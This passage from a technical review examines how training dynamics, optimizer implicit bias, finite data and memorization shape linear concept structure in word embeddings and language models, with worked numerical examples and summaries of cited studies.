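They then trained small ResNets to recognise coloured shapes, using 20 random seeds per setting. As the theory predicts, larger initial weights led to a lower peak cosine in the last layer. If either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction, the theory gives a final cosine of 1, which the cosine cannot overshoot. Ordinary classification labels often satisfy this condition, but Yang, Saxe and Latham warn that next-token prediction may not, because the actual next token is a random draw.

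### Word vectors learned from Wikipedia

The same S-shaped curves describe a model of real text. Word2vec is a method from 2013 that gives each word a vector and trains the vectors so that words that often occur near each other have large inner products. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss function with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors. With a suitable weighting of word pairs, training then fits the inner products to a table with the entries

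M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. A pair that occurs three times as often as it would by chance has an entry of 1, and a pair that never occurs has an entry of −2.

If the initial vectors are very small, the model learns the table's modes one at a time. Along a mode of strength λ, the variance of the word vectors takes about (1/λ) log(λ/initial variance) to rise to λ. Stopping early therefore limits the number of directions the vectors use.

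Karkada and colleagues trained both the approximate model and word2vec on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings. In both, the three strongest directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The approximate model completed 65.1 per cent of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0 per cent for word2vec, so the approximation loses little accuracy on this task.

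Karkada and colleagues found that the average difference vector for word pairs that share a concept, such as gender or verb tense, lies mostly in a handful of strong modes rather than in one of its own. The individual pairs scatter around this average. As the number of modes increased, the common direction at first stood out more from the scatter, then less, because the later modes contributed mostly noise. They varied the vectors' width rather than the training time, but in their theory a narrow model at the end of training is equivalent to a wide one stopped early.

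Analogy accuracy didn't always fall with this ratio. To complete "France is to Paris as Japan is to", the method computes Japan + Paris − France and looks for the nearest word. Extra dimensions moved this point further from Tokyo, but they also moved other words away from it, so Tokyo remained the nearest. So whether partial training gives better analogies depends on whether one measures how parallel the steps are or how many answers are correct.

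The same experiment shows how misleading an ideal minimum can be. With no limit on dimensions, the minimum of the word2vec loss is a table of log(P_ij / P_i P_j), apart from the effect of weighting. Karkada and colleagues computed the best 200-dimensional least-squares fit to this table, and it completed only 8.4 per cent of the analogies. They explain that the loss is so flat around its unconstrained minimum that gradient descent ends up far from it in any finite time. Because the low score is for a 200-dimensional approximation, it isn't evidence that the full table lacks analogies.

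### Whether the full optimum spoils analogies

Some theories describe analogies at the full optimum. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), for example, states exact conditions for them in terms of the complete table of log co-occurrences. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, studied what happens before training reaches that optimum, as the vectors incorporate one mode after another.

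In their model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words occur together. Suppose the attributes are rank, with strength 0.5, and gender, with strength 0.2. Two words that agree in both occur together 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times as often as chance, and two that differ in both occur together 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as often as chance. The table of these ratios for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" has four modes.

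| Mode added | Strength | Cosine between the two gender steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.0 | no gender step |
| Rank | 2.0 | no gender step |
| Gender | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Rank × gender | 0.4 | 0.33 |

With two modes, "king" and "queen" have the same vector. The third mode separates them and makes the analogy exact, but the fourth makes it inexact, so the complete solution represents the analogy less accurately than the three-mode solution.

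If the vectors fit the logarithms of the ratios instead, the product of the two attributes becomes a sum, so the interaction mode disappears and the analogy stays exact at the full optimum. On Wikipedia text, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors fitted to the logarithms completed analogies more accurately than vectors fitted to the raw ratios, and that the accuracy of the log-fitted vectors levelled off at high dimension. In simulations with random noise in the logarithms, accuracy fell again when the vectors had enough dimensions to reproduce the noise.

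The softmax model also works with logarithms, since its log-odds are linear in the embedding. If the true log-odds are exactly additive in the concepts, stopping early can't improve the analogies and can only leave concepts out. Early stopping can help when the log-odds contain interactions or noise weaker than the concept, and real text probably contains both.

Even then, no single stopping time suits every concept. In the example, the interaction between rank and gender is half as strong as gender but twice as strong as an attribute with a strength of 0.05. A run long enough to learn that attribute would learn the interaction first.

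### The order of learning in nonlinear networks

Linear networks learn only from pairwise correlations, whereas nonlinear networks can also use patterns among many variables at once. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 first classified images using simple statistics, such as means and covariances, and only later used more complex ones. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) makes the same general claim in its title.

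Fehlauer and colleagues saw Pythia language models learn the overall frequencies of tokens before they began to use context. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Chang and Bergen that extends this progression. After matching single-token frequencies, the models' predictions approach and then diverge from the frequencies of successively longer sequences.

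The order in which a network learns concepts depends on its training task. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that language models learned part of speech earlier than topic, whereas the strongest directions in word2vec corresponded to topics. A likely reason is that grammar strongly affects which word comes next, while word2vec largely ignores the order of nearby words.

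Some linear structure appears late in training. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that transformers trained on an artificial task first learned individual facts, then learned to combine them, and only then solved analogies. The last step followed a geometric alignment between the embeddings of different categories. Success at analogies was highly sensitive to settings such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and larger models weren't consistently better. A run that stopped before the alignment would lack this linear structure.

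### Probes across public checkpoints

Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The concepts included part of speech, grammatical relations, types of named entity and word frequency. At each checkpoint and layer, they trained a linear probe and subtracted from its score the score of a second probe, which was trained on random labels and so could succeed only by memorizing words.

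They also measured how strongly the next-token loss acted on each concept's directions. Their measure, Concept Energy, is the share of the loss gradient that lies in those directions, compared with the share for random directions and corrected for the random-label task. In the larger model, it mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 for the seven concepts with discrete labels, within the first 1 per cent of the 143,000 training steps. The first clear peak preceded the steepest rise in probe performance for 9 of the 12 concepts in the larger model and 11 of the 12 in the smaller one.

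Stopping before convergence is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem for basic grammatical and semantic categories. But learning continued after the first peak. Probe performance usually kept improving throughout training, and about 90 per cent of the Concept Energy measurements from step 64 onwards were positive.

More complex structure develops more slowly. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) tested whether linear probes could recover which things in a text are related, and how, at nine checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model. The probes' scores on both tasks rose gradually and had mostly not levelled off by the last checkpoint. This fits the idea that weak or complicated distinctions are learned last, although the two studies used different models and probes, and neither measured the strength of its concepts in the training text.

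### How far the linear theory reaches

The exact curves require small initial weights, squared error and no nonlinear steps, and language models meet none of these conditions fully. Changing the loss alone can remove the order in which modes are learned. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) simulated a simplified next-token model that learned all modes at the same time when trained with a reweighted squared loss. Karkada and colleagues get their clean sequence of steps by weighting word pairs in a particular way, and the modes of ordinary word2vec mix slightly during training.

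In the linear theory, a network learns one mode after another, so the number of directions in use only grows. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) examined how variance spreads over directions in Pythia and OLMo-2 checkpoints and found three distinct phases, a more complicated pattern than the linear theory describes.

Yang, Saxe and Latham extended their theory to very wide two-layer networks with nonlinear activation functions, and proved that two common kinds never make concept steps more parallel. They checked this in Gemma 4 E2B, an open transformer, by removing the activation function from one block. The steps became more parallel for all 18 concepts tested, and probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. This supports the theory's account of activation functions,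 but is not evidence about what happens during training.

The probe scores from Pythia and OLMo-7B also cannot show whether parallelism in language models peaks and then declines during training. In the example with an interaction between gender and rank, a probe trained on all four words stays almost perfectly accurate from time 2 onwards, while the cosine between the two gender steps falls from 0.97 to 0.50. Detecting such a decline in a language model would require measuring the angles between concept steps at each checkpoint.

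## What the optimizer selects among equally good solutions

Premise 3 requires training to reach a global minimum of the loss, but many networks may reach it or come equally close. An optimizer's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. Jiang and colleagues used this bias to explain why concepts become parallel even when their log-odds theorem doesn't apply.

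### The maximum-margin direction

A linear classifier sorts examples into two classes by the sign of w·x, where x is the example and w is a vector of weights. We can multiply every example of the second class by −1, so that w is correct when w·x is positive for every example. If such a w exists, the data are separable, and the logistic loss (the sum of log(1 + exp(−w·x)) over the examples) has no minimum. Doubling a correct w always lowers the loss, which approaches zero as w grows in any correct direction.

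Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent nevertheless approaches one particular direction from any starting point. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every example, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction, because the boundary perpendicular to it is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Gradient descent approaches it because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score w·x rises. The lowest-scoring examples therefore soon determine how w moves.

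Two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), are enough to show how slow this is. Take the exponential loss exp(−w·x), which behaves like the logistic loss at high scores, and very small steps starting from w = 0. The exact solution is

w = (log(t + 1), ½ log(4t + 1)),

where t is now the step size times the number of steps. The maximum-margin vector ŵ is (1, ½).

| t | Loss | Length of w | Angle between w and ŵ |
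|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.012 | 5.5 | 6.43° |
| 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 15.8 | 2.25° |
| 10¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 31.2 | 1.14° |

Between the last two rows, the loss falls by a factor of a million, but the angle only halves. Soudry and colleagues prove that these rates hold in general, with the loss shrinking like 1/t and the error in direction like 1/log t. One minus the cosine of the angle shrinks like 1/log² t, so it falls to a quarter when the angle halves. Pythia trained for 143,000 steps, and halving the error in direction that remains after that many steps would take about 20 billion steps.

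### Concept steps as classification problems

Jiang and colleagues' theorem about gradient descent concerns two contexts. One determines that the next word is female, the other that it is male, and both leave every other concept open. After the female context "king" has a probability of zero, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" should be infinite, and after the male context they should be minus infinity. Let Δ be g(queen) − g(king), and let f_F and f_M be the embeddings of the two contexts. The theorem holds the embeddings fixed and gives this pair of words the loss

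exp(−Δ·f_F) + exp(Δ·f_M).

This is a classification problem with weights Δ and two examples, f_F and −f_M. The pair "woman" and "man" has its own Δ but the same two examples. By Soudry and colleagues' theorem, both Δ vectors approach the same maximum-margin direction, so the cosine between them goes to 1 as the number of steps goes to infinity. Jiang and colleagues require only that the two embeddings differ, which isn't quite enough, because no Δ can separate them if they point the same way.

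If f_F is (1, 0) and f_M is (0, −2), this is the problem in the table. The Δs of different word pairs quickly become equal in the plane of these two embeddings. But a network has more than two dimensions, and every gradient is a combination of f_F and f_M, so the part of each Δ perpendicular to both embeddings keeps its random starting value. That part becomes negligible only because the rest of Δ grows like log t.

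If these leftover parts have length 5 and are perpendicular to each other for the two word pairs, the cosine between the gender steps is 0.55 at t = 10², 0.91 at 10⁶ and 0.97 at 10¹². If they have length 1, the cosine is 0.97 at t = 10². The slow rate is therefore a serious obstacle only when the initial weights are large.

Among other simplifications, the theorem keeps the embeddings fixed, whereas real training changes them too. A second theorem lets the embeddings change. Its main idea can be shown with one embedding vector u, one unembedding difference v and the loss L = exp(−u·v). A gradient step of size η adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v. This multiplies u + v by 1 + ηL and u − v by 1 − ηL, which turns the two vectors towards each other. If they start perpendicular with length 1 and the steps are small, their cosine is 0.98 by the time the loss is 0.01. If they start with length 3, the cosine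 at that loss is 0.46. The full theorem assumes that all the vectors start perpendicular to one another and have matching lengths, which is approximately true of random vectors in many dimensions.

The exponential loss also treats each word pair independently, whereas in a softmax all tokens share one denominator, and "king" belongs to a pair for rank as well as one for gender. The restriction to two contexts matters too, because when a model learns from too few kinds of context, its direction for one concept can depend on the value of another. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts.

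Finally, the mechanism works only if some probabilities are exactly zero. If "king" followed the female context once in a million times, the best log-odds would be finite, and training on the true distribution would settle there instead of moving towards the maximum-margin direction forever.

### Simulations and tests on LLaMA-2

In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependencies among binary concepts and trained a model to predict all the values from a partly masked list. The embeddings and unembeddings were free vectors with as many dimensions as there were concepts. The table gives the average cosine between the steps for the same concept.

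| Training data | Optimizer | Unembedding steps | Embedding steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 concepts, all contexts | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.972–0.997 | 0.971–0.985 |
| 3 to 7 concepts, all contexts | Adam | 0.910–0.996 | 0.918–0.977 |
| 10 concepts, at most 100 masks | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.915 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations missing | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.951 | 0.777 |
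| 12 concepts, some combinations missing | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.896 | 0.551 |

Missing combinations are normal in language, which has no word for most sets of properties. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings did worse there because the larger problems needed more training, or because the missing combinations created more zero probabilities.

These results don't isolate the cause of the linear structure. With seven concepts, 128 combinations share seven dimensions, and giving each concept its own direction may be one of the few ways to fit them all. Limited capacity could then produce the same result under any optimizer. A simulation with many more dimensions and no zero probabilities would rule out both limited capacity and margins as explanations.

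Jiang and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, to test the second theorem's prediction that a concept's embedding and unembedding steps point the same way. They averaged the differences between the embeddings of the same sentences in French and Spanish. This average was relatively similar to the unembedding direction from French to Spanish words and to the directions for related language pairs, and less similar to the directions for unrelated concepts.

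Jiang and colleagues also used sentence pairs from the Winograd Schema, which differ in a word or two, such as "weak" and "heavy". The average cosine between the embedding step and the unembedding step was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones. The theorem's limit is a cosine of 1, or an angle of 0°, whereas a cosine of 0.042 is an angle of 87.6°. They attribute the gap to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that need more than one dimension.

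Any model that predicts well would show some positive alignment between the embedding step and the unembedding step, regardless of the optimizer. A French context raises the odds of French words over Spanish ones, and by the log-odds formula this increase equals the inner product of the two steps, so the inner product must be positive. Only a large cosine would be evidence for the theorem, and the Winograd cosines are small.

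### Contexts with several continuations

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) keeps the softmax and the cross-entropy loss and allows a context to have several continuations. Gradient descent trains the unembeddings while the embeddings stay fixed. The support of each distinct context is the set of tokens that follow it at least once in the corpus.

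Suppose "The ruler of a kingdom is a" precedes "king" 60 times, "queen" 40 times and "banana" never. The training loss can approach its lower limit only if the log-odds of "king" over "queen" approach log(60/40), or 0.405, while those of "king" over "banana" grow without limit. Thrampoulidis proves that gradient descent does both, in separate components of the unembedding matrix:

- The component that controls logit differences within supports converges to a finite solution that matches the log-odds in the corpus.
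- The perpendicular component grows forever. Its direction is that of the shortest matrix that adds nothing to the differences within supports and puts every token in a context's support at least 1 above every token outside it.

The growing component depends on which tokens follow which contexts, but not on how often. There is only one shortest matrix, so two words that follow exactly the same contexts must have the same vector in it. Otherwise, swapping their vectors would give a second shortest matrix. The maximum-margin direction therefore contains no step from one word to the other, and whether "king" to "queen" is parallel to "man" to "woman" depends on the remaining terms, including the matched log-odds. If only male words can follow some contexts and only female words can follow others, the growing component contains a gender step, as in Jiang and colleagues' theorem.

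The result assumes that the fixed embeddings make both components possible. Having more dimensions than distinct contexts is enough if the embeddings are linearly independent, but a language model has thousands of dimensions and far more contexts. Thrampoulidis suggests that a nonlinear network could reduce this requirement. The log-odds in the theorem also come from repeated contexts. A long context that occurs only once has one observed next token, so it has no log-odds to match and imposes only margin constraints.

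On a finite corpus, this selection can also move the model away from the population optimum. A token with a true probability of one in a million will probably never follow a context that occurs only a thousand times, so training pushes its log-odds towards minus infinity although the true value is finite. Soudry and colleagues observed a related effect in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the growing weights increased the loss on the images it still misclassified.

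### Faster step sizes and Adam

The 1/log t rate arises because gradients shrink along with the loss, making each step smaller. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that step sizes that compensate for the shrinking gradients improve the rate to log t/√t for linear models with exponential loss. Between 10⁶ and 10¹² steps, log t/√t falls by a factor of 500, while 1/log t falls by a factor of 2. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) attributes an even faster rate of 1/t, also with aggressive step sizes, to Ji and Telgarsky.

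Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam classified every training example correctly but had not approached the maximum-margin direction after 2 million epochs. Adding momentum or using random mini-batches did not change the direction that gradient descent approaches. They did not determine which direction Adam approaches, but they report that for AdaGrad, a related method, the direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

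A crude version of Adam moves every coordinate by the same fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. With the examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), it moves along (1, 1) from the first step and stays 18 degrees from the maximum-margin direction. The weights grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than its logarithm, so the influence of their starting values fades much sooner.

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion can still hold after such a change of optimizer. All gender pairs share the same two examples, so their steps become parallel under any optimizer whose final direction depends only on the examples. The high cosines in the Adam simulations are consistent with this argument. The steps may not become parallel if the optimizer's final direction depends on the starting point.

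AdamW, a common variant of Adam, adds weight decay. Soudry and colleagues note that a fixed penalty on the size of the weights generally does not lead to the maximum-margin solution. The maximum-margin theorem is therefore at best an analogy for a network trained with AdamW.

### Equal loss, different performance

Language models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on later tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023) produced such models by training past convergence, by enlarging the model and by changing the training algorithm. Among models with equal loss, the flatter ones, whose loss rises more slowly when the weights change, did better. The paper measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and proves that the noise from random mini-batches biases training toward flat solutions. Thrampoulidis objects that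 a Hessian-trace analysis of this kind relies on a result for regression and doesn't apply to cross-entropy.

In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed which solution the optimizer selects. A corpus mixes sources such as code and mathematics, and two models with the same average loss can be at different distances from the best weights for each source. Nexus trains a copy of the model for several small steps on successive batches, then passes the copy's total movement to AdamW as if it were a gradient. Because each step starts where the previous one ended, this on average favours weights at which the gradients from different batches point in similar directions.

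The largest comparison used models with 3 billion parameters. The pre-training loss was 1.606 with AdamW alone and 1.602 with Nexus.

| Test | AdamW | With Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Average of eight tests | 37.1 | 40.3 |

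The small difference in loss is unlikely to explain the average gain. Another optimizer, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised the average by 2.3 points. In proportion, a reduction of 0.004 would raise the average by about 0.3 points, not 3.2. The gains were uneven, however. At 1 billion parameters, with equal pre-training losses, the average rose by 1.7 points and GSM8K by only 2. A stronger setting of Nexus further increased the agreement between gradients, but it also raised the pre-training loss to 1.622 and eliminated most of the average gain.

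Both papers measure downstream performance, not linear structure. A model could improve at mathematics without any change in the angles between its concept steps. Nexus is also designed to favor certain solutions during training, so its result doesn't show which solutions AdamW tends to reach by itself.

### Whether the bias supports the theorems or replaces them

On one reading, implicit bias supplies linear structure where the theorems' assumptions fail. This is most plausible for components that don't affect predictions. Marconato and colleagues noted that these components could be arbitrarily large at an exact optimum but seem to be small in real networks. Gradient descent could explain this, because every gradient for an unembedding is a linear combination of embeddings, so training adds nothing perpendicular to all of them. If the initial weights are small, or weight decay shrinks them,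 these components end up small.

On the other reading, the bias is an optimizer-specific explanation that replaces the theorems. This reading fits Jiang and colleagues' proofs better, because they depend on gradient descent, zero probabilities and unlimited training, but not on the fact that the network has learned the right log-odds.

A preference for large margins can't produce linear structure by itself. In the four-word example, the original and rearranged networks have vectors of the same lengths, and in both the correct word's logit exceeds every other by at least ρ, so their margins are equal. Yet only the original has a gender direction. The networks differ on contexts that determine gender but leave rank open, which only the original fits well. Jiang and colleagues' theorem uses contexts of this kind, so its linear structure comes from the data as well as the optimizer.

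Researchers could compare the two readings by training one architecture with several optimizers and initial weight sizes until all the runs have the same loss, then measuring the logit distances between runs and the angles between concept steps. If the predictions determine the structure, the same steps should be parallel in runs separated by a small logit distance, whatever the optimizer. If the optimizer determines it, parallelism should vary systematically with the optimizer or the size of the initial weights. The simulations with gradient descent and Adam, a small first comparison, produced similar structure under both.

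## Finite data and memorization

Premise 2 of the transfer argument is that the data are effectively unlimited, so every context appears often enough for the frequencies of the tokens that follow it to match their true probabilities. No real corpus is this large, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length.

### How often a context recurs

*Infini-gram* (2024) indexed 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text corpus, and compared the index with new documents from the same sources. For each token in the new documents, it found the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurs in the index. The median run was six tokens. A context of several hundred tokens will therefore almost always occur just once in a corpus, unless the corpus contains copies of the document. Godey and Artzi counted contexts directly in web text samples of up to a few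 million tokens, and nearly all the contexts were unique.

When a context occurs only once in the corpus, the token that followed it has a frequency of 1 and every other token has a frequency of 0. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) notes that the training loss can't fall below the entropy of these frequencies. If every context is unique, that limit is zero, which is far below the lowest possible population loss. A network can approach it only with logits that keep growing.

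Some of the zeros are correct because, as *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* points out, most tokens can't follow a given context. But many others result from having only one sample. For more than half of the tokens in the new documents, the longest matching run had a single continuation in the Pile. That continuation had a frequency of 1 but was the actual next token only 75 per cent of the time.

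### A lookup table and a shared estimate

Suppose eight contexts each occur once in a corpus, and the next word is always "king" or "queen". Four contexts come from texts about a country whose rulers are usually men, where "king" has a true probability of 0.75. The other four come from texts about a country whose rulers are usually women, where the true probability of "king" is 0.25. "King" follows three of the first four contexts and one of the second four.

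One solution is a lookup table that stores the observed token for each context and gives it a probability such as 0.99. A second averages over each country's contexts, and a third averages over all eight contexts. The last column of the table shows how many contexts a threshold on the log-odds of "king" assigns to the right country.

| Solution | Training loss | Population loss | Countries identified |
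|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.010 | 1.733 | 6 of 8 |
| One probability per country | 0.562 | 0.562 | 8 of 8 |
| One probability for all contexts | 0.693 | 0.693 | 4 of 8 |

The lookup table has by far the lowest training loss and the highest population loss. Raising its confidence to 0.999 lowers the training loss to 0.001 and raises the population loss to 2.591. Its log-odds also reflect which token happened to come next, so two contexts fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

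The corpus frequencies in this example equal the true probabilities. With other samples, the shared estimate would be somewhat wrong, but its error would shrink as the corpus grew. More text wouldn't help the lookup table, because it would mostly bring new contexts. The lookup table has the lower training loss, so if a network shares information between similar contexts, the cause must be something other than the loss, such as limited capacity, limited training or the optimizer's bias.

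### What counts as memorization

Some researchers say that a model has memorized a string if a prompt can make the model produce it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model may correctly add two numbers without having seen the sum before, and that suitable prompts can extract almost any string. They instead compare the trained model with a reference model that approximates the true distribution. The unintended memorization of a text x, in bits, is

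log₂ [max(p_trained(x), p_reference(x)) / p_reference(x)].

Memorization here means how much the trained model helps compress the text beyond what the reference model already achieves. With the true probabilities as the reference, the lookup table in the example has memorized 6.4 bits. About 4 of them come from the two contexts where the less likely token followed. The solution with one probability per country has memorized nothing.

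The choice of reference model determines which facts count as memorized. Many documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, so a good reference model predicts it too, and the fact counts as generalization. A telephone number from a single web page usually counts as unintended memorization, even if it is correct and useful.

Overfitting, unlike memorization, concerns the loss on new text. The lookup table both memorizes and overfits, but a network can do either without the other. It can store one telephone number without predicting anything else less accurately. It can also overfit without storing any particular passage, for example by estimating a token's probability as 0.60 instead of 0.70 from ten occurrences.

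### How much a language model can store

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits of information. As the datasets grew, the amount the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These values are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

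The rate also depends on the model and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter in its own family of transformers. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on how many facts a model can learn.

They then trained models on deduplicated web text. The loss on new text rose when the dataset was close to a model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between texts. With the largest datasets, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

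If the rate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for much larger networks, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model can store 43 billion bits, or 0.14 bits for each of its 300 billion training tokens. Under the scaling fit of Hoffmann and colleagues, text has an entropy of at least 1.69 nats (2.44 bits) per token. Even if Pythia used all its capacity for storage, it could hold only about 6 per cent of the unpredictable content of its corpus. It therefore could not store the full lookup table, and the failure of premise 1 limits the damage from the failure of premise 2. But 6 per cent of the corpus is equivalent to 18 billion tokens, so the model could still memorize many selected passages.

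*Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a network with k parameters and a vocabulary of W tokens can match arbitrary next-token distributions exactly for at most k/(W − 1) contexts. For 12 billion parameters and 50,000 tokens, that is about 240,000 contexts. This limit is stricter than the one for storing a single token per context, which takes much less information than storing a whole distribution.

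### What repeated passes change

During the first pass through a corpus, each batch contains text that hasn't yet influenced the weights. Its gradient is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss, and a smaller corpus mainly means fewer training steps. From the second pass onwards, the gradients lower the loss on text the network has already trained on, and the network can become a lookup table for that text.

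Filling a network's capacity can take very many passes over the data. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 256 passes over their dataset of 8 million random sequences. By then, one model had stored only a little over half as many bits from this dataset as from smaller ones. They expected it to store more with further passes. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is therefore a network's capacity after extensive repetition, and a network would probably store much less after a single pass.

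Even in a single pass over the training data, a model sees a passage repeatedly if many documents quote it. Morris and colleagues found that they had to remove duplicates carefully to measure how much training text can be extracted. They also tried to identify training texts by their low loss. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this worked almost perfectly with a small dataset (an F1 score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing), but the score fell to 0.55 with nine times as much data. Because these results describe average texts, the model could still have memorized a few texts completely.

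### Bounds on the error from finite data

A theorem by Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, limits the excess loss of a transformer trained on n documents with T tokens of context each. It assumes that the probability of the next token w is proportional to

exp[g₀(recent tokens)·φ₁(w) + h(recent tokens)·φ₂(w)].

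The function g₀ describes regularities that all documents share, such as grammar. The function h is the latent context, for example "friends in a bar", which makes "beer" more likely. Each document has its own randomly drawn h, which the network must infer from the tokens so far. Both functions must be smooth, so similar words have similar effects, and the vectors φ₂(w) must be spread almost evenly over a sphere. The trained transformer must be large enough and minimize the training loss exactly, although Kong and colleagues say an optimization error could be added. The loss covers only the last token of each document.

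Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the excess loss is then at most

W/n + n^(−2β₁/(2β₁ + m₁r₁)) + T^(−2β₂/(2β₂ + (m₂ − 1)r₂)) + W^(−2β₂/(m₂ − 1)).

Here W is the vocabulary size, β₁ and β₂ measure the smoothness of g₀ and h, m₁ and m₂ are the dimensions of the token vectors, and r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of recent tokens that g₀ and h use. The first term is the error from learning the token vectors, and the second is the error from learning g₀. With β₁ = 1, five recent tokens and two-dimensional vectors, the second term falls like n^(−1/6), so reducing it to a tenth takes a million times as many documents. The third term is the error from inferring h from a document of finite length, and more documents can't reduce it. The last term comes from the gaps between token vectors and is usually small.

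This bound limits the expected KL divergence from the true probabilities given h, but it doesn't constrain the network's embeddings. Even the true functions aren't unique, because different pairs of g₀ and h can produce the same probabilities, as Kong and colleagues note.

Kong and colleagues assume that logits are bounded, which offers a route from predictions to representations. No token's probability can then fall below a fixed minimum, so Nielsen and colleagues' inequality between KL divergence and logit distance applies. But for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the inequality is useful only when the KL divergence is below about 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The second term shrinks as n^(−1/6), so reducing it that far would take about 10⁴⁴ documents, ignoring constants. The assumption is also unrealistic. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that most tokens are extremely unlikely in real text, which bounded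 logits don't allow.

### Few training tasks and many

A transformer can also be trained on unlimited text from too few sources. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each prompt contained up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y = w·x plus noise, and the network had to predict y for each new x. The eight-dimensional vector w was the task. Every training prompt used one of M fixed tasks, chosen at random, with new examples and new noise.

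The best predictor for this training distribution averages the M tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. For new tasks drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as the original M, the best predictor is ridge regression, which estimates w from the examples without using the original tasks.

Suppose, in one dimension, that the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has w = 0.5. After ten examples with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the first predictor gives w = 1 e⁴⁰ times as much weight as w = −1 and predicts 1.00 for the next y, while ridge regression predicts 0.49.

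With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to do better than that predictor on new tasks but had a higher training loss. By 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it performed about as well as ridge regression on new tasks. The training distribution still contained only those tasks, so the transformer generalized because it had not reached the optimum for that distribution.

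Underfitting doesn't fully explain this result. More training prompts per task made the transformer more like the first predictor below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, and Raventós and colleagues found that training this transformer four times as long didn't change its threshold. Adding weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

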